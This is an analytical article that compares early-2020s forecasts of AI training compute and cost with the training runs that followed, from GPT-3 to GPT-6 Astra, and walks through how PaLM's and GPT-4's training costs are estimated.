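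The estimate of a million times GPT-3's computation is probably too high. Kaplan and colleagues' fits give about 140,000 times, or $700 billion if GPT-3 cost $5 million. But the conclusion does not depend on that figure. Even if the developers saved as much as possible by using only GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, they would need 5,700 times its computation, or $29 billion.

The person who made the prediction replied that neural networks had been growing by one to two orders of magnitude a year, partly because engineers kept finding more efficient ways to run them. Microsoft's ZeRO software, for example, was meant to support models with 100 trillion parameters. ZeRO spreads a model across the memory of many chips, which provides room for the parameters but not the computation needed to train them. Another participant asked whether the owner of such a model planned to leave it running "for the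 next decade or two", and proposed that forecasters count only computation, not parameters.

### Growth that slows down

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an imagined history with an entry for each year, in August 2021. In 2022, giant models trained on images as well as text make GPT-3 obsolete. In 2023, public excitement builds, training costs pass $100 million, and developers earn enough to recover them in the same year. By 2025 the models have trillions of parameters, but developers no longer favor simply making them bigger. They instead combine many copies into what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies and let them work for longer before answering. Clara Collier, who interviewed him for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, remarked that few people were forecasting such costs and revenues in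 2021.

Kokotajlo's figure of $100 million for 2023 is only a little more than Cotra had thought likely for the end of 2021, and much less than the billions that a dense model of 100 trillion parameters would have cost in 2023. He thus described much slower growth than Jones's timescale of "months" implied, though it was still rapid by the standards of any other industry.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also expected the pace of scaling to fall. In a late 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the dangers of AI, he said he still expected "truly massive training runs in the not that distant future". He thought that over the next 10 to 20 years, scaling would produce models with 10^12 to 10^16 parameters that matched people on short tasks. Those models would be about 6 to 57,000 times the size of GPT-3. He gave no cost or date for the massive runs.

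The most cautious figures come from a year later. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament how much the largest AI experiment would cost. The superforecasters among them, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median estimate of $35 million by the end of 2024, less than half of what Cotra had thought quite likely for the end of 2021. Hadshar calculated from their estimates for later years that they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. At that rate, spending would reach about $300 million in 2050, the sum Cotra had regarded as conservative for 2025.

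Many of the tournament's forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Some noted that training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. One team pointed out that the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion if the fast growth of the 2010s had continued, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Others expected a shortage of text to limit the size of models, or mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Forecasters who gave higher figures tended to start from what companies could afford, as Jones and Cotra had done.

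The superforecasters expected the least spending, but their forecasts still implied a training run far larger than GPT-3's. Their median estimate for the price of computation in 2024 comes to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At that price, $35 million buys 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 78 times GPT-3's training compute. They probably did not notice the implication, since they answered separate questions about money and chips.

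### Possibilities, scenarios and probabilities

The table lists the forecasts by date. The last column converts each one into a multiple of GPT-3, using the forecaster's own prices where they gave any.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Strength of the claim | GPT-3 multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, July 2020 | Projects 100 times larger | "Months" | Expected, without a probability | 100 |
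| Gwern, 2020 | Scaling by 100–1,000 times | None | Expected, but an arms race "unlikely" | 100–1,000 |
| Gwern, 2020 | Trillions of parameters for $10–100 million | None | Possible and useful | 2–20 |
| Cotra, 2020 | A run costing at least $20 million, then $80 million | End of 2020, end of 2021 | "Quite likely" | 8, then 33 |
| Cotra, 2020 | A run costing $1 billion | 2025 | Best guess; $300 million as conservative alternative | 1,300 |
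| Cotra, 2020 | A run costing $100 billion | 2040 | Best guess, if transformative AI seems within reach | Depends on later prices |
| Catanzaro, between November 2020 and June 2021 | $1 billion of computing time for one model | Five years | "Entirely possible" | 1,300, by the article's sum |
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | Training costs above $100 million; later, trillions of parameters | 2023; 2025 | Part of a scenario | Not given |
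| Catanzaro, September 2021 | One model with 100 trillion parameters | 2023 | "On track" | At least 571 if dense, far less for a mixture of experts |
| Christiano, late 2021 | Models with 10^12 to 10^16 parameters | 10 to 20 years | Expected, without a probability | Not given |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Largest experiment costs $35 million | End of 2024 | Median estimate | 78 |

Catanzaro's first forecast is harder to refute than his second because of its wording. He said only that a company could spend $1 billion of computing time on one model before the middle of 2026, so he may have been right even if none does. A critic would have to show that nobody could have bought or powered the machines, or that no sensible company would have wanted to. The words "on track" in his second forecast commit him to a number and a year, and a model with 30 trillion parameters at the end of 2023 would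 count against him.

Gwern claimed that scaling would continue to work and that rivals would be slow to react. A successful run at 100 times GPT-3 would support the first claim, whenever it happened, and an absence of such runs in 2020 and 2021 would support the second. But he gave no date after which an arms race would prove him wrong, so his pessimism about other laboratories could look accurate for years before turning out to be wrong.

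A scenario such as Kokotajlo's is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of coming true, all ten will come true only 11% of the time. Readers therefore have to judge the details one by one and ask how surprising each was when he wrote it. They also have to decide how to treat an event that he predicted correctly but for the wrong year. Kokotajlo predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China for 2024, two years later than they came, and Collier still gave him credit for foreseeing them.

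The size of the error in Cotra's $1 billion estimate matters more than whether spending crossed that line. A yes-or-no test would treat a largest 2025 run of $900 million the same as one of $35 million, although the first would have made her estimate excellent and the second would have made it wrong by a factor of almost 30. Spending is also only one input to her model. In 2025 John Crox compared forecasts of this type with data collected since 2020, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports his finding that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which combines spending, the price of computation and improvements in training methods. Her model could therefore have been too slow overall even if its spending figure was too high.

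None of the 2020 and 2021 claims about large runs came with a percentage. Percentages would have allowed a more exact comparison, but Christiano gave Yudkowsky an example of their limits. Suppose one person gives each of eight surprising events a 4% chance and another gives each a 12% chance. If none happens, the first person's forecasts fit the result better by a factor of (0.96/0.88)^8, or about 2. If exactly one happens, the second person's fit better by a factor of about 1.6. Even eight numerical forecasts would therefore give only weak evidence about which person understood AI progress better.

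## How fast training compute grew after GPT-3

Developers took between three and a half and just over four years to get from GPT-3 to a training run 100 times as large. Google probably reached that level with Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, and Meta certainly did with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The next tenfold increase came much faster. In February 2025, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3, which took about 1,500 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.

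### The largest known runs

The table lists the runs in the order developers revealed them. For the three models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the estimated number of operations is six times the parameter count times the token count, using the counts that the developers published. The later figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models.

| Revealed | Model and developer | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3 multiple | Evidence |
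|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1 | Disclosed |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 | Disclosed parameters and tokens |
| December 2021 | Gopher, DeepMind | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 | Disclosed parameters and tokens |
| April 2022 | PaLM, Google | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | Disclosed parameters and tokens |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 | Estimate from chips and training time |
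| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 | Estimate from hardware and test scores |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 120 | Disclosed parameters and tokens |
| February 2025 | Grok 3, xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,500 | Estimate from chips, training time and company statements |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5, OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25, perhaps several times more | 200 or more | Estimate from test scores |
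| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | 480 | Speculative estimate |
| July 2025 | Grok 4, xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 | Estimate |

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed that the chips sustain. The research firm SemiAnalysis analysed leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, so 25,000 of them could have performed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days, three times Epoch's figure.

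The share of top speed that GPT-4's chips sustained is the hardest of these numbers for outsiders to learn. At 49%, GPT-4 would have used 100 times as much training compute as GPT-3. NVIDIA's engineers reached 52% in a demonstration on 3,072 chips, so a multiple of 100 is possible, but 67 remains the best available estimate.

When a developer reveals too little even for this calculation, Epoch estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that would produce the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across tests. Epoch checked the method by leaving out one known model at a time and estimating its compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

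Gemini Ultra's figure is based partly on this method. If it is 1.6 times too high, the true multiple is below 100, so the date of the first hundredfold run is uncertain by seven months. There is little doubt about Llama 3.1 405B's figure, because Meta published the model's parameter count (405 billion) and the number of training tokens (15.6 trillion).

The dates in the table also don't show the delay between training and publication. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but did not publish it until a year later. So at least one large laboratory had trained a bigger model than GPT-3 within five months of Jones's post. But it was only 1.6 times as large, and outsiders couldn't have known about it when they judged Jones's forecast in 2021.

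### Records in parameters

Parameter counts grew much faster than training compute. In January 2021 Google presented the largest Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. Google reported that its training compute was 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Like Switch Transformer, it was a mixture-of-experts model, so its training compute can't be inferred from its parameter count alone.

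Alibaba went further that autumn with M6-10T, a 10-trillion-parameter model that its researchers trained on 512 chips within ten days. Even if every chip had been an A100 running at top speed, the run would have used 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what GPT-3 needed, although M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters.

Llama 3.1 405B's parameter count, by contrast, understates the growth in training compute. The model has only 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but Meta trained it on 52 times as much text, so its training took about 120 times as much computation. It has fewer parameters than Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from 2021, but took 44 times as much computation to train.

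Catanzaro's forecast of 100 trillion parameters by 2023 was wrong under every reading. The largest dense language model disclosed by the end of 2023 was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of his forecast. Alibaba's mixture-of-experts model M6-10T had 10 trillion, a tenth of his forecast, but Alibaba had announced it within weeks of his talk. Developers could have reached 100 trillion by adding more experts, but they mostly trained on more text instead. Even GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is rumoured to have only 10 trillion parameters, according to *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

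The forecast of a quadrillion parameters by 2023 was too high by another factor of ten. Kokotajlo's scenario had models with trillions of parameters in 2025, which fits rumours about GPT-4 and its successors, though their developers have not confirmed the sizes. Christiano forecast models with between 10^12 and 10^16 parameters in 10 to 20 years, so it is too early to judge the upper end of his range.

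### Jones's deadlines

In July 2020, Jones forecast a hundredfold increase within 18 months, or by late January 2022. The largest training run disclosed by then, Megatron-Turing NLG, used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. A hundredfold increase would have required a run 37 times as large, and the tenfold increase that Jones considered possible in 2021 would have required one almost 4 times as large.

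If the 18 months are counted from his reassessment in about April 2021 instead, they ended in about October 2022. By then Google had published PaLM, which took 8 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, only 20% short of the tenfold mark.

OpenAI, however, had already trained GPT-4. 华尔街见闻 reports that training ended on 8 August 2022, citing a post that OpenAI's president shared. The run used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3 and ended two months before the later deadline, but OpenAI did not reveal it until five months after the deadline. Jones had written "revealed", so nobody met his tenfold mark in time, though GPT-4 would have easily passed it if he had written "trained".

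| Deadline | Largest run revealed | Largest run known to be complete | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG, 2.7 times | Not certain, since PaLM appeared in April | Not revealed | Not revealed |
| October 2022 | PaLM, 8 times | GPT-4, about 67 times | Trained but not revealed | Probably not trained |

Jones had given the tenfold increase only a "substantial chance", so its failure to happen is weak evidence against his forecast. He also correctly called a hundredfold increase in the same period very unlikely. His reassessment was much more accurate than the forecast it replaced.

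Jones's original forecast also used the word "projects", and a project arguably begins long before its model is ready. If GPT-4's training lasted 90 to 100 days, it started around the beginning of May 2022, a little over 21 months after Jones's post. Preparations must have begun earlier, but OpenAI has not said when it committed the chips. Jones was fairly accurate about which firms would be involved. He had named Google and Facebook, which were the first two known to pass 100 times GPT-3's computation, 40 and 48 months after he wrote.

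### How researchers measure the trend

A growth rate estimated from a few record-breaking models is unreliable because it depends on which two are compared. The compute used in the largest known training run grew about threefold a year from GPT-3 to PaLM, then eightfold in the eleven months from PaLM to GPT-4. Researchers therefore fit a line through many models, plotting the logarithm of each model's training compute against its publication date. Steady exponential growth appears on this plot as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

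In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues used this method to find that training compute for notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Sevilla and Edu Roldán repeated the analysis for Epoch AI in 2024 with three times as many estimates, and found growth of 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Epoch calculated the interval by repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamplings of the data. A model counts as notable if a highly cited paper describes it, it set a record on a recognised test, it has historical importance, or it has many users.

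This result covers many models that were never intended to be the largest of their time. Forecasts of the largest runs are better judged against what Epoch calls frontier models, those among the ten with the most training compute when they came out. Their training compute grew faster over the whole period, at 5.3-fold a year, but growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9.

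The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024 (interval 7.4 to 12.2). Epoch found that growth among the ten largest slowed around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's publication, to about fivefold a year (interval 3.1 to 7.3). Its explanation is that language models started far behind the largest systems in other areas, such as game playing, and grew quickly until they caught up. GPT-3 came at the end of this period of unusually fast growth, so a forecaster who looked only at the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have extrapolated from that period.

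The data available in June 2020 already suggested that a hundredfold increase in training compute would take years rather than "months". Using only models published by then, Epoch finds that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for frontier models. At those rates, a hundredfold increase takes 2.4 to 4 years.

The best-known published trend at the time was steeper. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Its data ran from 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself. Sevilla and Roldán treat AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master as outliers because most of the computation for both went into simulating games to generate training data. When they include the two systems, growth appears faster before 2018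 and slower afterwards, at 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's trend therefore ended on an exceptional model, and anyone who extended it to language models was using a rate that was already out of date.

More recent figures are slightly higher than those from 2024. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the largest language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. A November version of its *Trends in AI* gives the same rate, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

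The results of these analyses depend on the starting date, the definition of a frontier model and the treatment of outliers, and the statistical intervals do not account for those choices. Epoch also cannot include undisclosed training runs. When it used only data from February 2022 to May 2024, its interval for annual growth widened to between 1.5 and 11.8 times, so two years of data are barely enough to distinguish slow growth from OpenAI's old trend.

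### How long a hundredfold increase takes

The time that a given increase takes follows directly from the growth rate:

years = log(increase) ÷ log(growth per year)

At 4.5-fold growth a year, the middle of the range Epoch recommended in 2024, training compute grows a hundredfold in about 3.1 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 4.5) and a thousandfold in 4.6 years. The table compares several growth rates with when developers revealed the first known runs of each size, in months from GPT-3's publication.

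| Growth | 10 times GPT-3 | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 20 months | 40 months | 60 months |
| 4.5-fold a year | 18 months | 37 months | 55 months |
| 5-fold a year | 17 months | 34 months | 52 months |
| Doubling every 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 11 months | 23 months | 34 months |
| What happened | 34 months (GPT-4) | 42 months (Gemini Ultra) or 50 months (Llama 3.1 405B) | 57 months (Grok 3) |

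The thousandfold increase came within two months of the date that 4.5-fold annual growth implies. The tenfold increase came much later than it would have at that rate, although PaLM got close after 22 months. The largest disclosed run grew only about twofold a year in the first year and a half after GPT-3, so sceptics in 2021 had good reason to think that scaling had slowed. GPT-4 alone then made up most of the delay.

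Jones's tenfold increase within 18 months would have needed growth of 4.6-fold a year, almost exactly the long-run trend. A hundredfold increase within 18 months would have needed 21-fold growth a year, or a doubling every 2.7 months, and one within a year would have needed a doubling every 1.8 months. Both rates are faster than even OpenAI's trend, so predicting a hundredfold increase within "months" meant predicting that growth would accelerate sharply, while it was in fact slowing.

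Epoch tested the fourfold and fivefold rates by projecting forward from GPT-3. At these rates, the largest run should have reached between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 appeared, and between 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 when Gemini Ultra did. Epoch's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, fall within these ranges. The test is not independent, because Epoch had fitted the trend to data that included both models. Grok 3 was not in that data. The same rates imply a run of about 700 to 2,000 times GPT-3's computation in February 2025, and Grok 3 also fell within that range.

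### The other forecasts, scored in computation

Cotra made her forecasts in dollars. Converted at the price of computation she used, they mean she thought it quite likely that someone would complete a run with about 8 times GPT-3's computation by the end of 2020 and one with about 33 times by the end of 2021. The first run known to have reached 8 times was PaLM, which Google published in April 2022. GPT-4 passed 33 times in August 2022, about seven months late. A secret run could have come earlier, but Gopher, the only large run that a major laboratory is known to have kept quiet about in 2020, used far less than 8 times GPT-3's computation.

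Cotra's assumptions implied that a 2025 training run would use about 1,300 times as much computation as GPT-3, and Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much. The five-year forecast was this close partly by luck, because Cotra combined $1 billion of spending with a price of computation that she later found to be almost ten times too high. The match in computation is therefore weak evidence for her forecast of spending.

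The article on Catanzaro's first forecast allowed for enough machines to do about 1,300 times GPT-3's computation. xAI passed that level in February 2025, before his five-year forecast period ended sometime between late 2025 and mid-2026. The superforecasters' 2022 forecasts were too low. Their answers implied that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would use 78 times GPT-3's computation, which is about half the estimate for Gemini Ultra and two thirds of what Llama 3.1 405B used.

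Training compute did grow 100- to 1,000-fold, as Gwern expected. He gave no deadline, so the time it took doesn't make his forecast wrong. He also doubted that many organisations would follow OpenAI, and for about two years few did. By mid-2025, though, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, or 32 times the computation used for GPT-3. They came from a dozen developers, including the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, the French start-up Mistral and the oil company Aramco.

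### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times the training compute of the previous one. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed more than 10^27 FLOP. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which was six months older. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in how developers divide compute between two stages of training.

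In pre-training, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In post-training, the developer adapts it to its intended uses, for example by rewarding correct answers to math problems. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more post-training productively, which led to "reasoning" models that work through a problem before they answer. Epoch roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance.

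Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, a model with the new methods could match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training was so cheap at first that tripling it added little, only $4 million in this example, while tripling pre-training would have added $400 million.

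Epoch mostly cites a lack of time to explain why OpenAI chose not to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or to give a smaller model so much post-training that its total training compute exceeded GPT-4.5's. Post-training needs suitable tasks and data, which take time to collect, and many experiments, which take longer and use more compute on a large model. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI could have a better model ready by the summer if it worked with a smaller one.

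Chips were also scarce. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. Such a run would have made nearly half of OpenAI's chips unavailable to customers and experiments for about three months.

Epoch's comparison covers only final training runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the total computation behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably greater than for GPT-4.5. Jones and most of the other forecasters had assumed that a firm with much more computing power would use it for a much larger run. OpenAI instead put more of it into research on how to train a better model with a smaller run.

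Epoch expected the decrease to be temporary. One estimate is that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and further growth would then raise the total substantially.

The estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is less certain than the comparison with GPT-5. Epoch estimates 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from test scores, but it also expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. At that price, even the $200 million in Epoch's illustration would buy 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times the estimate from test scores. GPT-4.5 may therefore have used anywhere from 200 to more than 600 times as much compute as GPT-3.

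By 2025, a record in training compute was a less useful measure of what AI systems could do than it had been in 2020. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Grok 4 used more training compute than any other known model when it appeared, but it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

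### What outsiders know about the models of 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released many stronger models since Grok 4, but they do not publish parameter counts or the amount of training text, so outsiders can't use the usual rule to estimate those models' training compute.

The most information has come out about GPT-6 Astra. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds that the training lasted 90 to 120 days, but gives no source. Its training compute can be estimated from these numbers in the same way as GPT-4's. A Blackwell chip performs up to about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit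 numbers, and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. If the chips sustained 30–40% of their top speed, the run used between 6 × 10^26 and 1 × 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, or between 1.2 × 10^27 and 2.1 × 10^27 at 8-bit.

Astra's multiple would then be between 1,900 and 6,600. Most of this range comes from not knowing the precision, which was hardly an issue in 2020. Precision also makes the comparison with GPT-3 less exact, because an 8-bit operation takes less circuitry and energy than the 16-bit operations developers used in 2020. It is also unclear from the reports whether the 90 to 120 days include post-training. Some observers guess that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used about 10^27 FLOP, but they start from the number of chips the company could have devoted to it, so they are estimating how much compute Anthropic could have used.

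Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 would put the largest run at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, and fivefold growth would put it at almost 8 × 10^27. Only the highest estimate for Astra reaches the lower figure. Either growth has slowed since Grok 3, or some company has completed a larger run without disclosing it. Epoch's estimate of fivefold annual growth since 2020 can't show which is true, because the largest run it includes is from mid-2025.

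In late 2025, Epoch AI's You expected no pre-training run to reach 10^27 FLOP until 2027, but Astra may already have done so. The institute's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Outsiders will struggle to tell which of these three estimates was closest as long as the leading companies keep their compute figures secret.

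## What PaLM and GPT-4 cost

Google disclosed enough about PaLM for outsiders to estimate that its training run cost roughly $9–23 million at rental prices. OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4, and figures for its cost range from $40 million to more than $100 million, mostly because they measure different things.

### PaLM

Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, started from a sentence in Google's paper about the hardware. Google had trained PaLM on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours, then on 3,072 of them for 336 hours. TPUs are chips that Google designs for its own data centres and rents to customers but doesn't sell. The total is:

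6,144 × 1,200 + 3,072 × 336 = 8,404,992 chip-hours

The remaining step is to price a chip-hour, which is where Heim's results differ. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) lists three of them: $17 million, $9.2 million and $23.1 million.

Heim got the $17 million estimate by multiplying the chip-hours by Google's rental price. This implies a price of about $2 per chip-hour, which he elsewhere gave as the price of a TPU v3, the previous generation. For the $9.2 million estimate, he replaced the TPUs with Nvidia A100s at the cloud provider Lambda's prices, which implies $1.09 per chip-hour. The substitution is reasonable because the two chips have similar top speeds, and the gap between the estimates comes almost entirely from the two companies' different prices.

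For the third estimate, Heim ignored the reported hours and divided PaLM's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the number of operations that a dollar of rented computing would buy, which gave $23.1 million. If he again assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 11.6 million chip-hours, over a third more than Google needed. Each chip would then have sustained about 61 trillion operations per second, whereas Google's averaged 84 trillion.

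An error in the assumed speed can also make a cost estimate too low. Google reported that the chips training its Pathways Language Model (PaLM) reached 57.8% of their top speed, or about 159 trillion operations per second. Dividing PaLM's training compute by that speed gives 4.4 million chip-hours, about half the true number. The 57.8% includes calculations the chips repeated to save memory, and it doesn't account for downtime. Reported chip-hours are a better starting point where they exist.

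All three figures are probably well above what Google paid, since it trained PaLM in its own data centre in Oklahoma. In August 2022, even outside customers could get 37% off the price of a TPU v4 if they committed to renting it for a year, and 55% off for three years. The larger discount would reduce $23.1 million to $10.4 million, and Epoch AI points out that Google presumably still made a profit at that discount.

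Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024*, an annual survey of the field, used rental prices collected by Epoch AI to estimate that PaLM cost $12.4 million after adjusting for inflation, or $1.48 per chip-hour. Grabien reproduces this figure. Epoch's researchers normally used the price for a three-year commitment, because private quotes from cloud companies were often much lower than the public prices. $12 million is a better single estimate at realistic rental prices than either end of Heim's range.

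### Calculating the amortised cost of GPT-4

Rental prices include the cloud company's profit. Cottier and colleagues avoid this by calculating the amortised cost of a run:

amortised cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 + electricity

A chip's value includes its share of the server and network. The bracket converts chip-hours into chip-years, at 8,760 hours a year. Hardware loses 28% of its value each year, and the factor 0.32 is a straight-line approximation of that loss that is accurate enough for runs of a few months.

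Leaked details of GPT-4's training allow the same calculation. If OpenAI used 25,000 A100s for 95 days, the run took 57 million chip-hours, or about 6,500 chip-years. A new A100 with its share of the server and network cost about $30,600. Nvidia began shipping the chip in about August 2020, and the run began in about May 2022, when 1.75 years of depreciation had reduced its value to $17,400. At a continuous depreciation rate of 0.32 per year, the hardware would have lost $17,400 × 6,500 × 0.32, or about $36 million, in value during the run.

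For electricity, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the hardware's maximum power by the share it draws on average (75% for Nvidia chips), by an allowance for cooling and power distribution (1.1 at the largest data centres), and by the industrial price of electricity. An eight-chip A100 server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts. At about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for GPT-4 cost about $3 million. The total comes to about $40 million, matching the study's published estimate.

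Under this method, older hardware costs less to use. With new A100s at their original price, the same run would have cost about $67 million. Discounting a chip is sensible once better ones are available, but it makes the amortised cost depend on when a developer trains as well as on how much.

The difference between rental and amortised cost is especially large for Google. Cottier and colleagues combined an estimate of a TPU's manufacturing cost with the price of an Nvidia chip of equal performance, and estimated that a TPU cost Google about $5,000, a third of the price of an A100. If PaLM's training began half a year after Google announced the TPU v4, the formula gives about $2.7 million before electricity, less than a quarter of the AI Index figure.

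Whether Gemini Ultra cost more than GPT-4 depends on the method used. At rental prices, Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, according to Stanford HAI, more than twice as much as GPT-4. Its amortised cost was $30 million, less than GPT-4's. Cottier and colleagues explain that Google avoided Nvidia's profit margin and that its chips had lost about half their value in the two years before it trained Gemini Ultra.

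Cottier and colleagues are 90% confident that the true amortised cost of a model trained on Nvidia-type chips is between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12–160 million. The range for models trained on TPUs is 0.2 to 5 times. Most of the uncertainty comes from chip prices and the number of chip-hours.

### Altman's "more than" $100 million

The only figure from OpenAI came from its chief executive, Sam Altman. At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked him about speculation that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. He replied that it had cost more and did not elaborate, according to Kundu in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

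The AI Index estimate of $78 million and some of the others are lower than Altman's figure, but they do not contradict it, because he didn't say which measure of cost he was using.

| GPT-4 figure | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Amortised cost | Final run, including electricity |
| $78 million | Cloud-rental cost | Final run at rental prices |
| $90 million | Amortised hardware over the whole project | Final run and experiments, without staff |
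| About $140–190 million | Development cost | Final run, experiments and staff |
| More than $100 million | Not stated | Altman's remark |

Development cost is the most natural explanation. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used throughout GPT-4's development cost $90 million. This is close to the $40 million cost of the training run multiplied by 2.2, their typical allowance for experiments and failed attempts. Hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost of the four models they examined, so GPT-4's total was probably about $140–190 million.

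Altman might also have meant only the final run. The AI Index figure equals $1.38 per chip-hour, and the run would have cost OpenAI more than $100 million if Microsoft, its cloud provider, had charged more than $1.75. Nobody outside the two companies knows the price they agreed on. Altman's remark is good evidence that OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4 by some measure, but it doesn't show whether the final run alone cost that much.

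Staff costs are harder to estimate than hardware costs. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors OpenAI listed, 284 for GPT-4 compared with 25 for GPT-3. They assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the model and cost $330,000 a year, including shares, which puts the cost of GPT-4's contributors at about $19 million a year. But the share of working time could be anywhere from 5% to 80%, and the value of shares in a young company is largely guesswork.

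*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), published with the first version of the study, attributes 47–67% of development cost to hardware, 29–49% to staff and 2–6% to energy. If company shares are left out of staff pay, the staff portion falls to roughly between a fifth and a third. These figures exclude data-centre buildings and the cost of acquiring training data.

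### How fast costs grew

Cottier and colleagues also used their method to measure how costs changed over time. From a database of 796 notable models, they selected those published between October 2015 and December 2023 that had an estimate of training compute and were among the ten largest when they came out. The amortised costs of these 45 frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1), doubling about every nine months.

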